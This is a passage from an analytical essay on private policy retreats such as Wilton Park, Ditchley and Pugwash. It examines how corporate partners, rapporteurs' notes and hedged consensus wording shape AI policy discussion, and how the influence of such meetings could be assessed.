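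Google's material framed the meeting from the start. In its advance notice, Wilton Park relied on *AI Works for Governments*, a study that Google commissioned from the consultancy PwC. It wrote that the study "demonstrates" that wide use of AI in the public sector can bring three kinds of benefit by 2035, although this is a forecast. Wilton Park also warned of weak institutions, exclusion and threats to privacy. At the meeting, the opening remarks linked the PwC study to AI Sprinters, a Google framework with four "pillars": cloud-first infrastructure policies, large-scale skills training, modern national data systems and enabling regulation. The programme later included an on-stage conversation with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

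In the report's conclusions, Wilton Park tells governments to advance "four enablers", namely cloud-first policies, national AI skills, modernised data systems and risk-based regulation. Google's framework has almost the same list in the same order, but with "enabling" instead of "risk-based". The report does not show whether participants found Google's framework persuasive after two days of argument or the people who wrote the report reused an existing structure.

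The session summaries include some advice that Google would probably not have chosen. They recommend using more than one cloud provider, considering open-source software and writing exit plans into contracts. They also raise the possibility that small local models would suit some countries better than relying on the most advanced ones. But the opening highlights, which are as far as many officials will read, include the cloud-first recommendation and leave out the explicit warnings about dependence on a single supplier. They do mention "sovereign deployments", meaning systems that remain under a country's own control.

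Authorship matters for the same reason. The Wilton Park report names Timothy Persons as author and rapporteur, and says that Tom Bushby of Wilton Park and Juliana Moura Bueno of Google "collaborated". It gives the collaborators' employers but not Persons's, and does not explain what collaborating involved. Moura Bueno might have checked names and dates, or might have helped decide what the meeting had concluded. The session summaries contain more than a hundred recommendations, four of which appear in the highlights as "priority actions". Whoever chose those four had more influence over the public record than most of the people who spoke.

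According to an editor's note, AI tools helped with the highlights graphic and with "the drafting of select sections of text", but Persons did all the analysis and takes full editorial responsibility. The disclosure is clear and drafting with AI is now ordinary, but the note does not identify the sections. One recommendation, about defining success before scaling up, appears under two sessions in nearly identical words. Two groups may have reached the same view, or the repetition may be an accident of drafting. Wilton Park deserves some credit for disclosing Google's role and the use of AI tools, since nobody could ask about them otherwise.

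Wilton Park held its December 2024 meeting on AI in Africa with the same two partners, but also "in association with" the African Leadership University and the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The May 2026 report lists no such associates from the regions concerned.

### Children as hosts of the opening session

Three weeks earlier, Wilton Park had held its meeting on childhood and AI with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the NSPCC, and with support from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology. Large technology companies attended as guests, not partners. Young people designed and led the opening session, the slot given to the PwC study at the May meeting, rather than only giving testimony. Wilton Park reports that many participants thought this one of the best examples they had seen of including young people in a policy discussion.

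These partners had interests too. The department was running a national consultation on children's lives online, and the NSPCC campaigns for stronger protection. The young guests were experienced advocates, so they were unlikely to be typical of people their age. The participants seem to have noticed this, because their first suggestion was to involve children from a wider range of backgrounds and from all four nations of the United Kingdom. Even so, people whom the policy would affect helped set the terms of the discussion. In May, by contrast, a company that hoped to sell to the governments supplied much of the framework, although those governments could at least claim to speak for their citizens.

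### Is the access fair?

The argument against these meetings is that they give private interests an unearned say in policy. Time with officials is valuable, hosts and partners decide who gets it, and the public can neither see who said what nor reply.

Wilton Park advertises "unique access to groups of experts", and Ditchley's trustees say that it engages people "with direct influence over outcomes". Hosts cannot easily promote that access to donors while telling critics that it is worth little because nobody at the table decides anything, even though the formal proceedings do not produce decisions. The Global Impact Group's price of £6,100, a negligible sum for Meta, suggests a modest view of what the access is worth, but it might equally mean that members pay less than its value.

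It is harder to object to selection itself. Someone has to choose the forty or fifty guests, and choosing them by lot would produce a poor discussion of chip supply. Officials need people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for a handful of companies. This argument for inviting them is strong when few others have the knowledge, such as how a laboratory tests a model before release. It is much weaker for the May 2026 meeting, because procurement officials, rival suppliers and governments that regret an earlier contract know at least as much as Google about whether a country should put cloud computing first.

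Hosts also try to balance their guest lists. Women made up 43 per cent of Wilton Park's participants in 2025/26, and guests came from 151 countries. Balance by sex and nationality is worthwhile, but a meeting could achieve both and still include nobody who opposed the partner's proposals. Participants rated Wilton Park's choice of guests 4.44 out of 5, but the survey covered only people it had chosen to invite.

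The hosts can answer the charge of secrecy by pointing to their public reports and to rules that let guests repeat what they heard. Ditchley also briefs journalists and officials after its conferences. But the report on the May 2026 meeting came out in September and attributed almost nothing. A digital rights group that disagreed with the cloud-first advice would have been responding to an anonymous argument four months after the officials had left. The group also could not know whether someone at the meeting had already made its case and failed to persuade the others.

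Even if all this is right, a company gains an unearned say only if the meeting gives it something it would not have got anyway. Google can reach the Foreign Office without Wilton Park, but in May it may have gained an audience of leaders from three regions at once, with the British government as co-host. A small charity might never get two days with senior officials any other way. If the meetings stopped, large companies would still have their private appointments, without a critic present, and the gap in access could widen. This seems to be the best defence of residential meetings, but it depends on the charity being invited.

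People can reasonably claim a say because they have expertise or because a policy will affect them, but not because they pay. The objection to payment is therefore weaker at Ditchley, which depends on its own investments. The greater danger there is a circle of people who keep inviting each other. Refusing corporate money, as Fathom does, would remove one source of doubt at Wilton Park, though foundations and ministries have agendas as well. The objection is most convincing where a commercial partner also supplies the reading and helps with the report, as happened, on the public evidence, at the May 2026 meeting. It remains unproven that Google influenced the guest list, or that it paid.

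Wilton Park could easily settle some of this. A list of guests and their employers would show whether Google's competitors and critics took part. If Wilton Park follows its usual practice, its 2026/27 accounts will show whether Google contributed money, but not how much. Knowing the amount would help to distinguish a main sponsor from a minor one. Wilton Park could also explain in one sentence what the Google collaborator did to the text. The most direct evidence would be the number of guests each partner proposed, which Wilton Park could also publish.

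Other organisations already publish much of this. St George's House's *The Future of Philanthropy* (2025) also lists guests by name and affiliation. The Centre for European Reform's *Corporate members* groups the think tank's corporate donors by the size of their gifts, with Google in the lowest band and Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in the next. Chatham House publishes a list of its donors and identifies the largest institutional ones, including the Foreign Office. Some guests are also willing to be seen. Participants in what appears to be the May 2026 meeting talk about AI on camera in Wilton Park's video series *Harnessing and adopting AI in the public sector*.

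Publishing guests' names would be a problem at some meetings, such as those with dissidents or intelligence officials, and the Chatham House Rule forbids hosts to reveal who attended. At most meetings, hosts could publish a count of guests by sector without breaking any confidence. Wilton Park already collects these figures, since it publishes them for the year as a whole.

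## What the published notes show and what they leave out

People who were not invited have to rely on what the host or the guests publish afterwards. Some of these texts were agreed to by everyone named on them, while others are one person's account of two days of discussion.

### Four kinds of public text

The most common kind is the summary note, the host's own account. Ditchley's longer notes close with a disclaimer that the text gives the director's "personal impressions" and commits no participant to its content. One such note, the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), covers a conference on 23 and 24 February 2023. It has no publication date, but the director looks back on Google and Meta releasing rivals to ChatGPT "within weeks", so it was probably written at least a few weeks after the meeting. Sunnylands, an American retreat centre, held a meeting on AI and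 geopolitics with the research organisation RAND from 12 to 14 December 2024. Sunnylands' *Disruptive Geopolitical Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported "meaningful progress" towards a research agenda only five days later.

A rapporteur's report has a named author. Wilton Park prints a standard disclaimer under each one, including Dunn's (2026) report on childhood and AI: "The reports reflect rapporteurs' personal interpretations of the proceedings." According to the next sentence, they do not necessarily represent the rapporteur's views either. The two statements are compatible, since people can summarise an opinion without sharing it. But Wilton Park, the FCDO and the rapporteur all decline to adopt the recommendations, and the participants never signed them. Dunn's report came out three months after the meeting and Persons's, on emerging economies, after four.

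The scientists at Ditchley signed a statement in October 2023, which ITU cites with 19 names. Anyone who signs such a statement has accepted its wording and can be asked to defend it, but the signature does not bind the person's employer.

The fourth kind is a set of principles that the host publishes and participants "welcome". Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley developed the Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks with participants after the King's September meeting. The King's Foundation, which has its headquarters at Dumfries House, "welcomes the publication" of the principles, according to D'Cruz (2026) in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, but it could do so without agreeing with any of them. In the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed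 the principles themselves but did not promise to follow them. Readers can easily miss the difference, since the headline of the Associated Press story in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) makes the companies sound like joint authors.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who approves it | Whom it commits | Time after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary note | The host, sometimes its director | The host | Nobody | Five days at Sunnylands; often undated at Ditchley |
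| Rapporteur's report | A named rapporteur | The rapporteur and presumably the host | Nobody | Three to four months at Wilton Park in 2026 |
| Signed statement | Organisers and signatories | Every signatory | The signatories, as individuals | The 2023 statement has the same dates as the meeting |
| Principles that participants "welcome" | The host, after talks with participants | The host; the participants' part is unclear | Nobody, unless a participant makes a separate promise | About eleven weeks |

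The report on the October 2023 consultation at Windsor is hard to place in the table. St George's House lists a rapporteur, Katharine Scarfe-Beckett, among the participants, but the report has no byline, disclaimer or signatures. It uses "we" throughout, as if all 34 guests had agreed to every line. The file's web address suggests St George's House put it online in January 2024, about three months after the meeting.

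### What three of the notes contain

Ditchley's February 2023 conference was about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. The note lists 41 participants, including people from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, DeepMind, Anthropic, Stability AI, the Korean company Naver, the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Nobody from OpenAI is on the list, although the director describes "regretful jealousy" of its success.

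The main finding was that people who were building and funding the technology kept returning to its dangers, including the chance that it might "spin out of control". They described the models as grown rather than written, because developers train a model on data and cannot check the result line by line as they can with ordinary code. Participants therefore thought it would be hard to make the models reliably do what people intended. They expected performance to rise steeply over the next two years and thought governments knew too little to respond.

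The director listed 15 recommendations under a heading that describes them as "not consensus but arising in the discussion". Five have questions as titles. Participants discussed making companies disclose safety information, making developers liable for what they release, and retraining people whose tasks AI takes over. The boldest title is "Create government-controlled labs for the most edgy work on AI", but the text beneath it does not describe any such lab. It reports only that some participants feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be created by accident and that others were less worried.

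The note is most useful on the participants' disagreements. Some thought AGI might be only "zero to three years" away, and the group debated this repeatedly. On open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, one side wanted every country, company and individual to have its own AI agent, while the other wanted fewer organisations to have the technology. Some thought existing regulation would be enough if adapted, and others thought it wholly inadequate. Participants also disagreed about whether the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs, was a good model for regulating AI. Some argued that slowing development was the only responsible course, though the director adds that no one really expected this to happen.

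The director also listed questions that the conference did not properly address. They included fairness between rich and poor countries, and the energy use of AI, which somebody raised but the group did not consider. Few hosts publish such a list. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a missing subject was uncontroversial, too sensitive to print or left out for lack of time.

St George's House also disclosed a gap in its October 2023 report, but this one was deliberate. The organisers "consciously omitted" existential risk and bias from the framework for discussion, though they acknowledged that bias was relevant to the topics they kept. Yet the next page of the report concludes that human misuse of AI is a greater existential risk than a machine intelligence out of control. At least one guest was familiar with the subject, as Anders Sandberg came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,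 which studied such risks. But the comparison deserves little weight because the organisers had kept one of the two dangers off the agenda.

The participants broadly agreed that short-term risks needed immediate attention, and they expected people to abuse AI before the British elections of 2024. Each working group produced requests, and most also made offers:

- The misinformation group asked for open-source tools and recommended a public "trustmark" for good algorithms.
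- The group on social disruption wanted design principles based on human dignity, and clear ways to opt out of data collection.
- The group on dangerous activities asked for international bans on some uses of AI, a possible "Hague-style" tribunal, and accident reporting like that in aviation.
- The group on lawmaking wanted a website explaining the rules on AI, and a place to test systems against those rules, perhaps starting with adult social care.

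The report acknowledges that people who worry about short-term risks disagree with those who worry about long-term ones, but it is less forthcoming about the details. It argues that the two groups need not agree on the level of risk to act on the dangers already present. Participants also did not settle whether lawmakers should regulate the data that goes into AI systems, the material that comes out, or both.

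Some of the offers can be linked to particular guests' organisations. The misinformation group offered a Microsoft product for protecting elections, and Microsoft had one person at the meeting. The lawmaking group asked for compulsory ethics sessions for people who work with AI and named Cumberland Lodge, a charity with two guests present, as one possible provider. These links do not prove who made either suggestion, but readers can see which organisations might benefit because St George's House published both the offers and the guests' names.

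The same report ends with a ChatGPT summary, printed unedited, from a prompt asking for about 200 words. The summary leaves out the decision to exclude existential risk and bias, and the split between the two camps. In the full report, the misinformation group offers a cross-party manifesto that the Cambridge AI centre would suggest, but ChatGPT's version presents this as the group's own recommendation. A human summariser in a hurry could easily make the same changes. They could also happen when a host summarises its own summaries, as Wilton Park now does in *The Wilton Park Signal*, a series from September 2026 that draws together insights from across its events.

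Ditchley's account of its February 2025 conference on national security is far shorter, a single unsigned paragraph of 169 words with no list of participants. The formal sessions lasted nine hours and 25 minutes. The paragraph includes the finding that AI would be transformative, the complaint that governments were not acting on what they knew, and a mention of AI's possible use in developing biological and chemical weapons. Its one clear recommendation is that leaders should take part in realistic crisis exercises to experience the scale of what is coming.

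The paragraph includes no disagreement, although the Ditchley Foundation had told the conference rapporteur in its programme to identify "areas where agreement was not reached". It seems unlikely that the rapporteur found none in two days on autonomous weapons, arms control and who should own the risks of powerful AI. The disagreements were probably dropped when the text was cut to 169 words.

Comparing the published paragraph with the Ditchley Foundation's terms of reference helps to separate what the guests added from what the host had already written. The paragraph does not answer the questions in the terms of reference about a treaty for AI or government control of AGI. Its remark about using AI to strengthen democratic societies and alliances largely repeats the framing in the terms of reference. The crisis exercises and the gap between what governments say and what they do appear only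 in the published paragraph, so they are the best candidates for ideas that came out of the discussion, although the director could have thought of them beforehand.

Ditchley seems to be publishing less about its AI meetings than it used to. Its 2017 and 2023 notes are long and name everyone who came. In June 2026, nearly four months after its conference on AI and work, Ditchley's page for the event still had only the advance outline. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (2026), a one-day meeting that April was partly meant to help shape Ditchley's own future agenda. Participants may have fuller notes that outsiders cannot see.

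### Agreement without numbers

In its February 2025 paragraph, Ditchley reports "near-unanimous agreement" that AI would be transformative. The timetable had no vote, so this was someone's impression of what participants thought. People who stayed silent may or may not have agreed. "Near-unanimous" also implies at least one dissenter, whose reasons might have been the most interesting part of the discussion. This person may have thought that AI would matter less than the others did, or only later.

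The claim is also very broad. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and someone who expects it to destroy democracy can both call it transformative, as can two people who disagree by thirty years about when the change will come. Near-unanimity on such a claim is much less informative than a narrow majority for a specific policy, such as inspecting data centres. People who spend two days at a conference on AI are also likely to think it is important before they arrive.

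According to Dunn, at the end of the April 2026 meeting on childhood, "participants suggested" that next steps could be a set of British principles on AI and children, a representative youth forum, a youth AI safety institute and further conversation. "Participants suggested" could mean that a couple of people mentioned an idea or that the whole room wanted it, and "could be" makes the statement more tentative still. Saying that the meeting "called for" a youth safety institute would overstate Dunn's account.

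Rapporteurs and directors use several such phrases. The Ditchley Foundation's note on its January 2024 conference about AI and democracy contains some of the clearest examples.

| Phrase | What it was about | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One participant" | A distinction between AI that works for people and AI that works on them | One person said it | How many silently agreed |
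| "Participants suggested" | A youth AI safety institute, in 2026 | The idea came up | Whether two people or forty supported it |
| "Not everyone agreed" | AI gaining forms of reasoning within two years | At least one person objected | Which side was larger |
| "Generally agreed" | AI models becoming smaller and cheaper within two years | The writer noticed little opposition | Whether anyone doubted it but kept quiet |
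| "Near-unanimous agreement" | AI being transformative, in 2025 | The writer noticed very little opposition | Who dissented, and from what |

These phrases describe how much support a view had, which is a poor guide to whether it was right. In January 2024, participants disagreed about whether AI would develop forms of reasoning within two years. AI companies released models trained to reason step by step before the end of that year. A reader who considered only the forecast participants agreed on would have missed the more important one.

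Figures can mislead as well. In the January 2024 note, Ditchley attributes to the International Monetary Fund an estimate that AI will affect 60 per cent of jobs. Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024), an account of a conference held a month later, repeats the 60 per cent figure without a source, but as the share that will have "incorporated elements of AI by 2025". This may be the same estimate, altered in conversation, or a different one. The later note also gives October 2023 as the date of the Bletchley summit, which took place in November. These slips are small, but they suggest that nobody checks such notes as carefully as an official report. It would be unwise to quote a number from one without finding the original source.

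A plain warning from the host helps readers interpret the notes. *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (Social Cyber, 2026), written after a workshop on AI policy in July 2026, states that its points were not a consensus and that the framing was largely the organisers' own. Ditchley's 2023 heading on recommendations also makes clear that they were not a consensus. Few readers would guess from the 2025 paragraph alone that the framing was largely the host's, although the host had set the questions there too.

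### How the notes changed between 2017 and 2026

In December 2017, the Ditchley Foundation's director wrote that general AI was a long way off, "in the view of this group at least". By February 2023, some participants at Ditchley thought it might take three years or less. By February 2025, the terms of reference mentioned AGI as something that governments might have to take charge of. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 refer to "potential existential risks", according to ABC News, a subject that St George's House had left out three years earlier.

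Attitudes to government also changed. In 2017 the group thought a regulator or watchdog would be premature and that countries which held back would fall behind. In 2023 some participants argued for a slowdown, and in 2025 the complaint was that governments were doing too little. The shift towards caution was uneven, however. In January 2024 participants agreed that the threat to jobs was no reason to stop developing AI, and the director found "more techno-optimism than techno-dystopianism" at the conference on work and education the following month.

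The guests changed, so this series is not a poll of expert opinion. Many of the 2023 guests worked for or invested in AI companies, and only seven people, about a sixth of the 2023 group, were on both the 2017 and 2023 lists: Nigel Shadbolt, Matt Clifford, Ian Hogarth, Sophie Hackford, Rebecca Finlay, Julie Brill and Kenneth Cukier. Some of the seven may have changed their minds about AGI, or they may all have kept their views while newcomers supplied the shorter forecasts. The director's outlook may also have shifted, which would affect the notes even if nobody else's did.

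The notes are better evidence of what a well-connected group was willing to discuss at the time. In 2017 the director dismissed "more hyperbolic claims" about the speed of progress in one sentence. Five years later, forecasts of rapid progress were part of the main argument, and people from the leading companies were present.

Several of the forecasts have held up poorly. "A long way" has no date, so nobody can check it. "Zero to three years" ran out in February 2026, when no AI system could yet do most of the mental work that people are paid for. But those who gave that forecast were right to expect very fast progress. According to Fathom, Anthropic reported at the 2026 Ashby Workshops that its model Claude now did all of the company's coding, up from 40 to 60 per cent five months earlier. In the week that Ditchley published the principles, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told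 a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that humans had to stay in control of it.

The 2017 group also misjudged what would be scarce. Many participants expected the best algorithms to become freely available, so whoever had the most data would win. By 2023, participants worried about access to clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips and about how few companies had such clusters.

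The Windsor group at St George's House correctly predicted that AI would be abused in elections, but its suggestion that this was the danger to plan for first is harder to defend in hindsight. In its February 2025 terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation wrote that people had certainly tried to influence elections with AI during 2024, but that most attempts did not seem to have been decisive, with Romania as a possible exception.

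### Remarks from the room

Fathom handles confidentiality differently. Its Ashby Workshops use the Chatham House Rule, but the 2026 report prints some remarks word for word, and Fathom says it had explicit consent for each quotation. Someone on a panel of national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted to do more to show the public "how crazy fast this feels". In the session on fraud, a participant said there was now "a scam for everybody".

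The Ashby report also covers disagreements in more detail than Ditchley's paragraph of the year before. Former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed about what was at stake but not about how much risk to accept. One thought the evidence of continuing progress justified measures such as export controls, while the other wanted policies that would still work if the technology developed differently. Fathom traces the dispute to the deeper question of whether America gains more from controlling AI or from spreading it. The report describes both positions and roughly who held them, but not which official held which.

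The notes also record participants' reactions. When a panellist suggested preparing for AI that could substitute for human workers, the audience reacted with "visible discomfort". Participants in another session had to imagine that AI could replace every job by 2030. They came with ideas about unemployment insurance and retraining, but by the end they were asking what purpose people's role in the economy served. Participants who designed a body to rate AI products for children came to doubt that any rating system could anticipate the most dangerous conversations.

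Quoting people with their consent makes the report livelier but also filters what it includes. People are more likely to approve a remark that makes them look thoughtful than one that embarrasses their employer, and Fathom chose which of the approved remarks to print. The Anthropic figure is still useful because it is attributed to the company, so journalists can ask Anthropic what it counts as coding.

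Fathom also mixes its own proposals into the account. Under a heading about institutions that cannot keep up with the technology, it recommends independent verification organisations ("IVOs"), which would check AI systems from outside and, it writes, create trust without holding back innovation. It does not attribute this view to any participant or record any objection, although a company facing such checks might well have had one. Because the passage appears among quotations, readers may assume that participants supported the idea.

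### What an outsider can infer

A note is good evidence that a subject came up. If Ditchley's director reports that some participants wanted to slow AI development down, then, barring a mistake, at least one person at Ditchley argued for it in February 2023. Several such reports show at least part of the range of opinion in the room, though the director may have left out views at either end. This is useful to anyone who wants to know which arguments officials and companies have already heard.

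The 2025 paragraph doesn't mention AGI or autonomous weapons, but this does not show that the national security group ignored them. Ditchley had included both in the questions it sent out, and guests probably talked about them for hours.

A note usually doesn't show who held a view, either. One exception is the 2023 note's description of a demonstration of Naver's telephone service for elderly people in Korea. The participant list includes only one person from Naver, who probably gave it. Most guesses are weaker. The call for open-source agents would suit Stability AI, which publishes its models, but it might equally have come from one of the academics. A reader who matched remarks to names in this way would get some wrong, and the people wrongly named could not correct the record without helping to identify the real speaker.

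The notes are most likely to leave out specific details. A director can safely publish a general worry about losing control of AI, but a remark that one laboratory's latest model had deceived its testers would point to the laboratory, so a careful director would blur it or leave it out. Non-attribution therefore makes the notes vaguer than the conversations, probably most of all for information from AI companies, which a government would most want. How much information is lost this way is unknown.

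The notes may also misdescribe people who were not there. In the 2017 note, the director wrote that trade unionists tended to have a poor understanding of what AI could mean and that labour needed better representation in the discussion. The criticism may have been fair, but none of the 45 listed participants came from a trade union, so nobody was there to dispute it on the unions' behalf.

An outsider who wants more can compare a note with the questions the host sent out, as with the 2025 paragraph, or approach people on a participant list. The Ditchley Rule leaves guests free to describe the substance of a discussion. There are 41 published names for the February 2023 conference, but Ditchley's account of the 2025 meeting gives none. Advance lists are not a reliable guide to who attended, since an early St George's House list included a Socitm executive who is missing from the final one.

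## What would count as evidence of influence

A meeting had influence if something happened that would not have happened without it, or would have happened later or in another form. A published note can show that somebody at a meeting argued for a policy, but showing that the meeting changed anything is much harder, because the policy may have been coming anyway. Three AI cases raise this question: the scientists' dialogue at Ditchley before the Bletchley summit, Wilton Park's work for the British government, and the Dumfries House meeting with its ten principles.

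Cold War historians have had the same difficulty. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) distinguishes direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. One can claim indirect influence for almost any well-attended meeting, so it helps to divide influence more finely.

### Six forms of influence

| Form | What happens | Trace it leaves | Rival explanation |
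|---|---|---|---|
| New contacts | Guests meet people they later work with | Emails, joint projects | They work in one field and would soon have met |
| Changed beliefs | A guest leaves with a different view | Answers to the same question before and after | The guest was already changing their mind |
| Agenda influence | An official process takes up a new subject | Successive drafts of an agenda | The subject was in the news |
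| Wording | A phrase or proposal from the meeting enters an official text | Two texts to compare | Both texts borrowed from a third |
| Change of position | A government or company adopts a policy it would not otherwise have adopted, or not then | Internal advice, records of decisions | An election, a budget or pressure from allies |
| Action | Somebody spends money, passes a law or founds an institution | Accounts, statutes, the institution itself | Any of the above |

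Forms of influence further down the table leave traces that are easier to find, since anyone can read a law, but they are harder to link to the meeting. The two people involved can confirm a new contact, but a change in policy usually involves ministers, lawyers, finance officials and lobbyists, any of whom might have brought it about without the meeting. Policy changes also take longer to follow a meeting, which leaves more time for other causes. The forms don't have to occur in the table's order, since an official can copy a useful sentence into a text without believing it.

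In 2015 Wilton Park held a meeting on human rights and large sporting events with the Swiss foreign ministry and the Institute for Human Rights and Business. William Rook, chief executive of the Centre for Sport and Human Rights, says the meeting "kick-started a process" that led to the centre's launch. His testimony is good evidence because it links one meeting to one result. But the meeting was held to build agreement on creating such an organisation, so its organisers presumably wanted one beforehand. The centre may have launched some years earlier because of the meeting, or it may never have launched without it, and Rook's remark is consistent with both.

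### Four tests and how they mislead

On Think Tanks' *How on earth do you measure the impact of your events?* calls measuring events "a murky field" and gives strong media coverage as an example of immediately obvious value. The host of a private meeting deliberately gives up that kind of evidence, but outsiders can still check timing, wording and testimony, and consider what would probably have happened without the meeting.

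Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A meeting could have led to a clause that first appears in a later draft, but it was not the source of a clause already in an earlier one. Timing is therefore better for ruling out influence than for proving it. Hosts like to hold meetings shortly before big decisions, when officials want to talk, and the decision follows whether or not the meeting was useful. Wilton Park describes one of its discussions as "a milestone on the road" to the British development conference of May 2026, which the government would presumably have held anyway.

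Distinctive wording is better evidence, since two people rarely come up with the same odd phrase or unusual number independently. It most often misleads when both took it from a shared source. If a government that sent officials to Wilton Park's May 2026 meeting later adopts a "cloud-first" policy, those officials may have picked up the phrase at the meeting, directly from Google, or from another government.

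When a list of recommendations is long, some are likely to match later policy by chance. Persons's report on that meeting has more than a hundred. If each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming policy somewhere without the meeting, about five would, and the host could present them all as successes. Campaigners and negotiators have less room to claim chance matches. DFID (2013), then Britain's aid department, wrote guidance on evaluating influence that its own staff could use, including teams seeking specific agreements on the boards of international agencies. Such a team can compare the result with the aim it set beforehand, but a host that takes no position has no aim of this kind to compare with.

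Participants can describe things that no document records, such as the conversation that changed their mind. But hosts choose which testimonials to print, and guests may praise a meeting because they enjoyed it or hope to be invited back. Testimony can also understate influence, because an official who took an idea from a company's lobbyist over dinner may prefer to remember it as the department's own. The most convincing witness would be someone who drafted the official text, can identify the sentence that changed and gains nothing by crediting the host. Notes made at the time are stronger evidence than memories ten years later.

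None of these checks shows what would have happened without the meeting. Investigators have to rely on comparisons, such as with what a department was planning beforehand or what a similar government did when it sent nobody. Selection biases many of these comparisons. People who accept an invitation to spend two days on the dangers of AI are often worried already, so they will probably do more about those dangers than people who stayed away, even if the meeting taught them nothing. A host with too few places could draw lots for the last ones among equally suitable candidates and, a year later, compare those who got in with those who did not. The groups would be tiny at first but would grow over several years of meetings.

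An official may also hear the same idea at several meetings. Suppose three hosts each introduce an official to the case for testing AI models before release, and any one of the conversations would have been enough to lead to the policy. If any one meeting had not taken place, the policy would still have happened, so on a strict definition none of the three made a difference, although together they did. It then makes more sense to ask what the meetings changed as a group, and to distrust a host that claims the entire result.

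### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. With I for influence and C for the appearance of a clause in an official text, it reads:

P(I | C) = P(C | I) × P(I) ÷ [P(C | I) × P(I) + P(C | not I) × P(not I)]

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Before reading the text, an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a meeting shaped what the drafters did on some point. If it did, the clause guests wanted would appear 90 per cent of the time. But the clause is popular and would appear 60 per cent of the time without the meeting's influence.

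In 1,000 such cases, the meeting would have shaped the drafting in 300, and the clause would appear in 270 of those. It would also appear in 420 of the other 700. Of the 690 cases with the clause, 270 would therefore involve influence, or about 39 per cent. Finding exactly what the guests asked for raises the probability of influence by only nine percentage points, from 30 to 39 per cent.

If the clause would appear only 5 per cent of the time without the meeting, it turns up in 35 of the 700 cases. Influence then accounts for 270 of the 305 appearances, or about 89 per cent. The meeting was equally effective in both versions, but the clause was less likely to appear without it in this one. An odd detail is therefore stronger evidence of influence than a major principle that everyone supports.

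The starting figure also matters. An observer who began at 10 per cent would reach about 14 per cent with the popular clause and 67 per cent with the unusual one. People who disagree about how much private meetings usually achieve can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clause.

Praise from guests is weak evidence of influence. Suppose a host could find a grateful participant to quote in 80 per cent of cases with influence and 70 per cent of cases without. For the popular clause, such a quotation would raise the probability of influence from 39 per cent to about 42. The absence of a public mention is also weak evidence against influence, because of the confidentiality rules. If officials would name the meeting in a public document in only one in ten cases of influence, and never otherwise, finding no mention would lower the original 30 per cent only to about 28.

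### The Pugwash scientists and nuclear arms control

The Pugwash conferences of Western and Soviet scientists are the best-known precedent. Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the meetings with helping to bring about two treaties in particular, though the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. British Pugwash (2025) says that American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. It also says that this meeting and later discussions influenced the treaty. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the treaty's content does not fit it well, because seismic boxes were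 mainly useful for detecting underground explosions and the treaty left underground tests legal.

Public alarm about fallout is a strong rival explanation for the treaty. In slides that Pugwash (2025) published, the physicist Frank von Hippel describes the treaty as an environmental measure rather than arms control. The public was especially alarmed after a survey of baby teeth in St Louis drew attention to radioactive strontium. Von Hippel argues that testing continued underground because Soviet leaders feared the American demand for at least eight inspections a year on their territory. Pugwash itself arose partly from worries about fallout, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019). The same alarm may have produced both the meetings and the treaty, in which case the fact that the meetings came first is weak evidence that they influenced it.

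The case for influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is stronger. The two superpowers took the counterintuitive step of agreeing to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had argued that such defences were dangerous because the other side could overwhelm them by building more warheads. They had also argued that defences would tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis, since the attacker would then need to stop only a weakened reply.

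Soviet scientists did not at first accept the American argument against defences. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, argued in favour of them. Informal meetings with American scientists followed, and by the end of the year he seems to have become more sympathetic to their argument. Accounts of his views differ, and some of the evidence comes from Americans who met him before and after, but this looks like a real change of belief. Soviet scientists had few other chances to discuss nuclear strategy with Americans, and Pugwash had created the personal ties that made the private meetings possible.

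There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists who attended Pugwash meetings told Soviet leaders, or of how the leaders responded. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry for his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, which Kraft and colleagues treat as the seminal work on Pugwash. He showed that scientists who attended had connections to the leadership, and that officials followed the discussions. In 1967 a leading scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed openly about missile defence, and the dispute came to the leaders' attention.

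One of Evangelista's most valuable documents is a report on the first 15 years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972. According to slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, he credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the test ban and treaties on the seabed and biological weapons. Evangelista and colleagues point out that he was trying to justify continued support from the Soviet government, so his report deserves the same caution as any other host's account of its own success.

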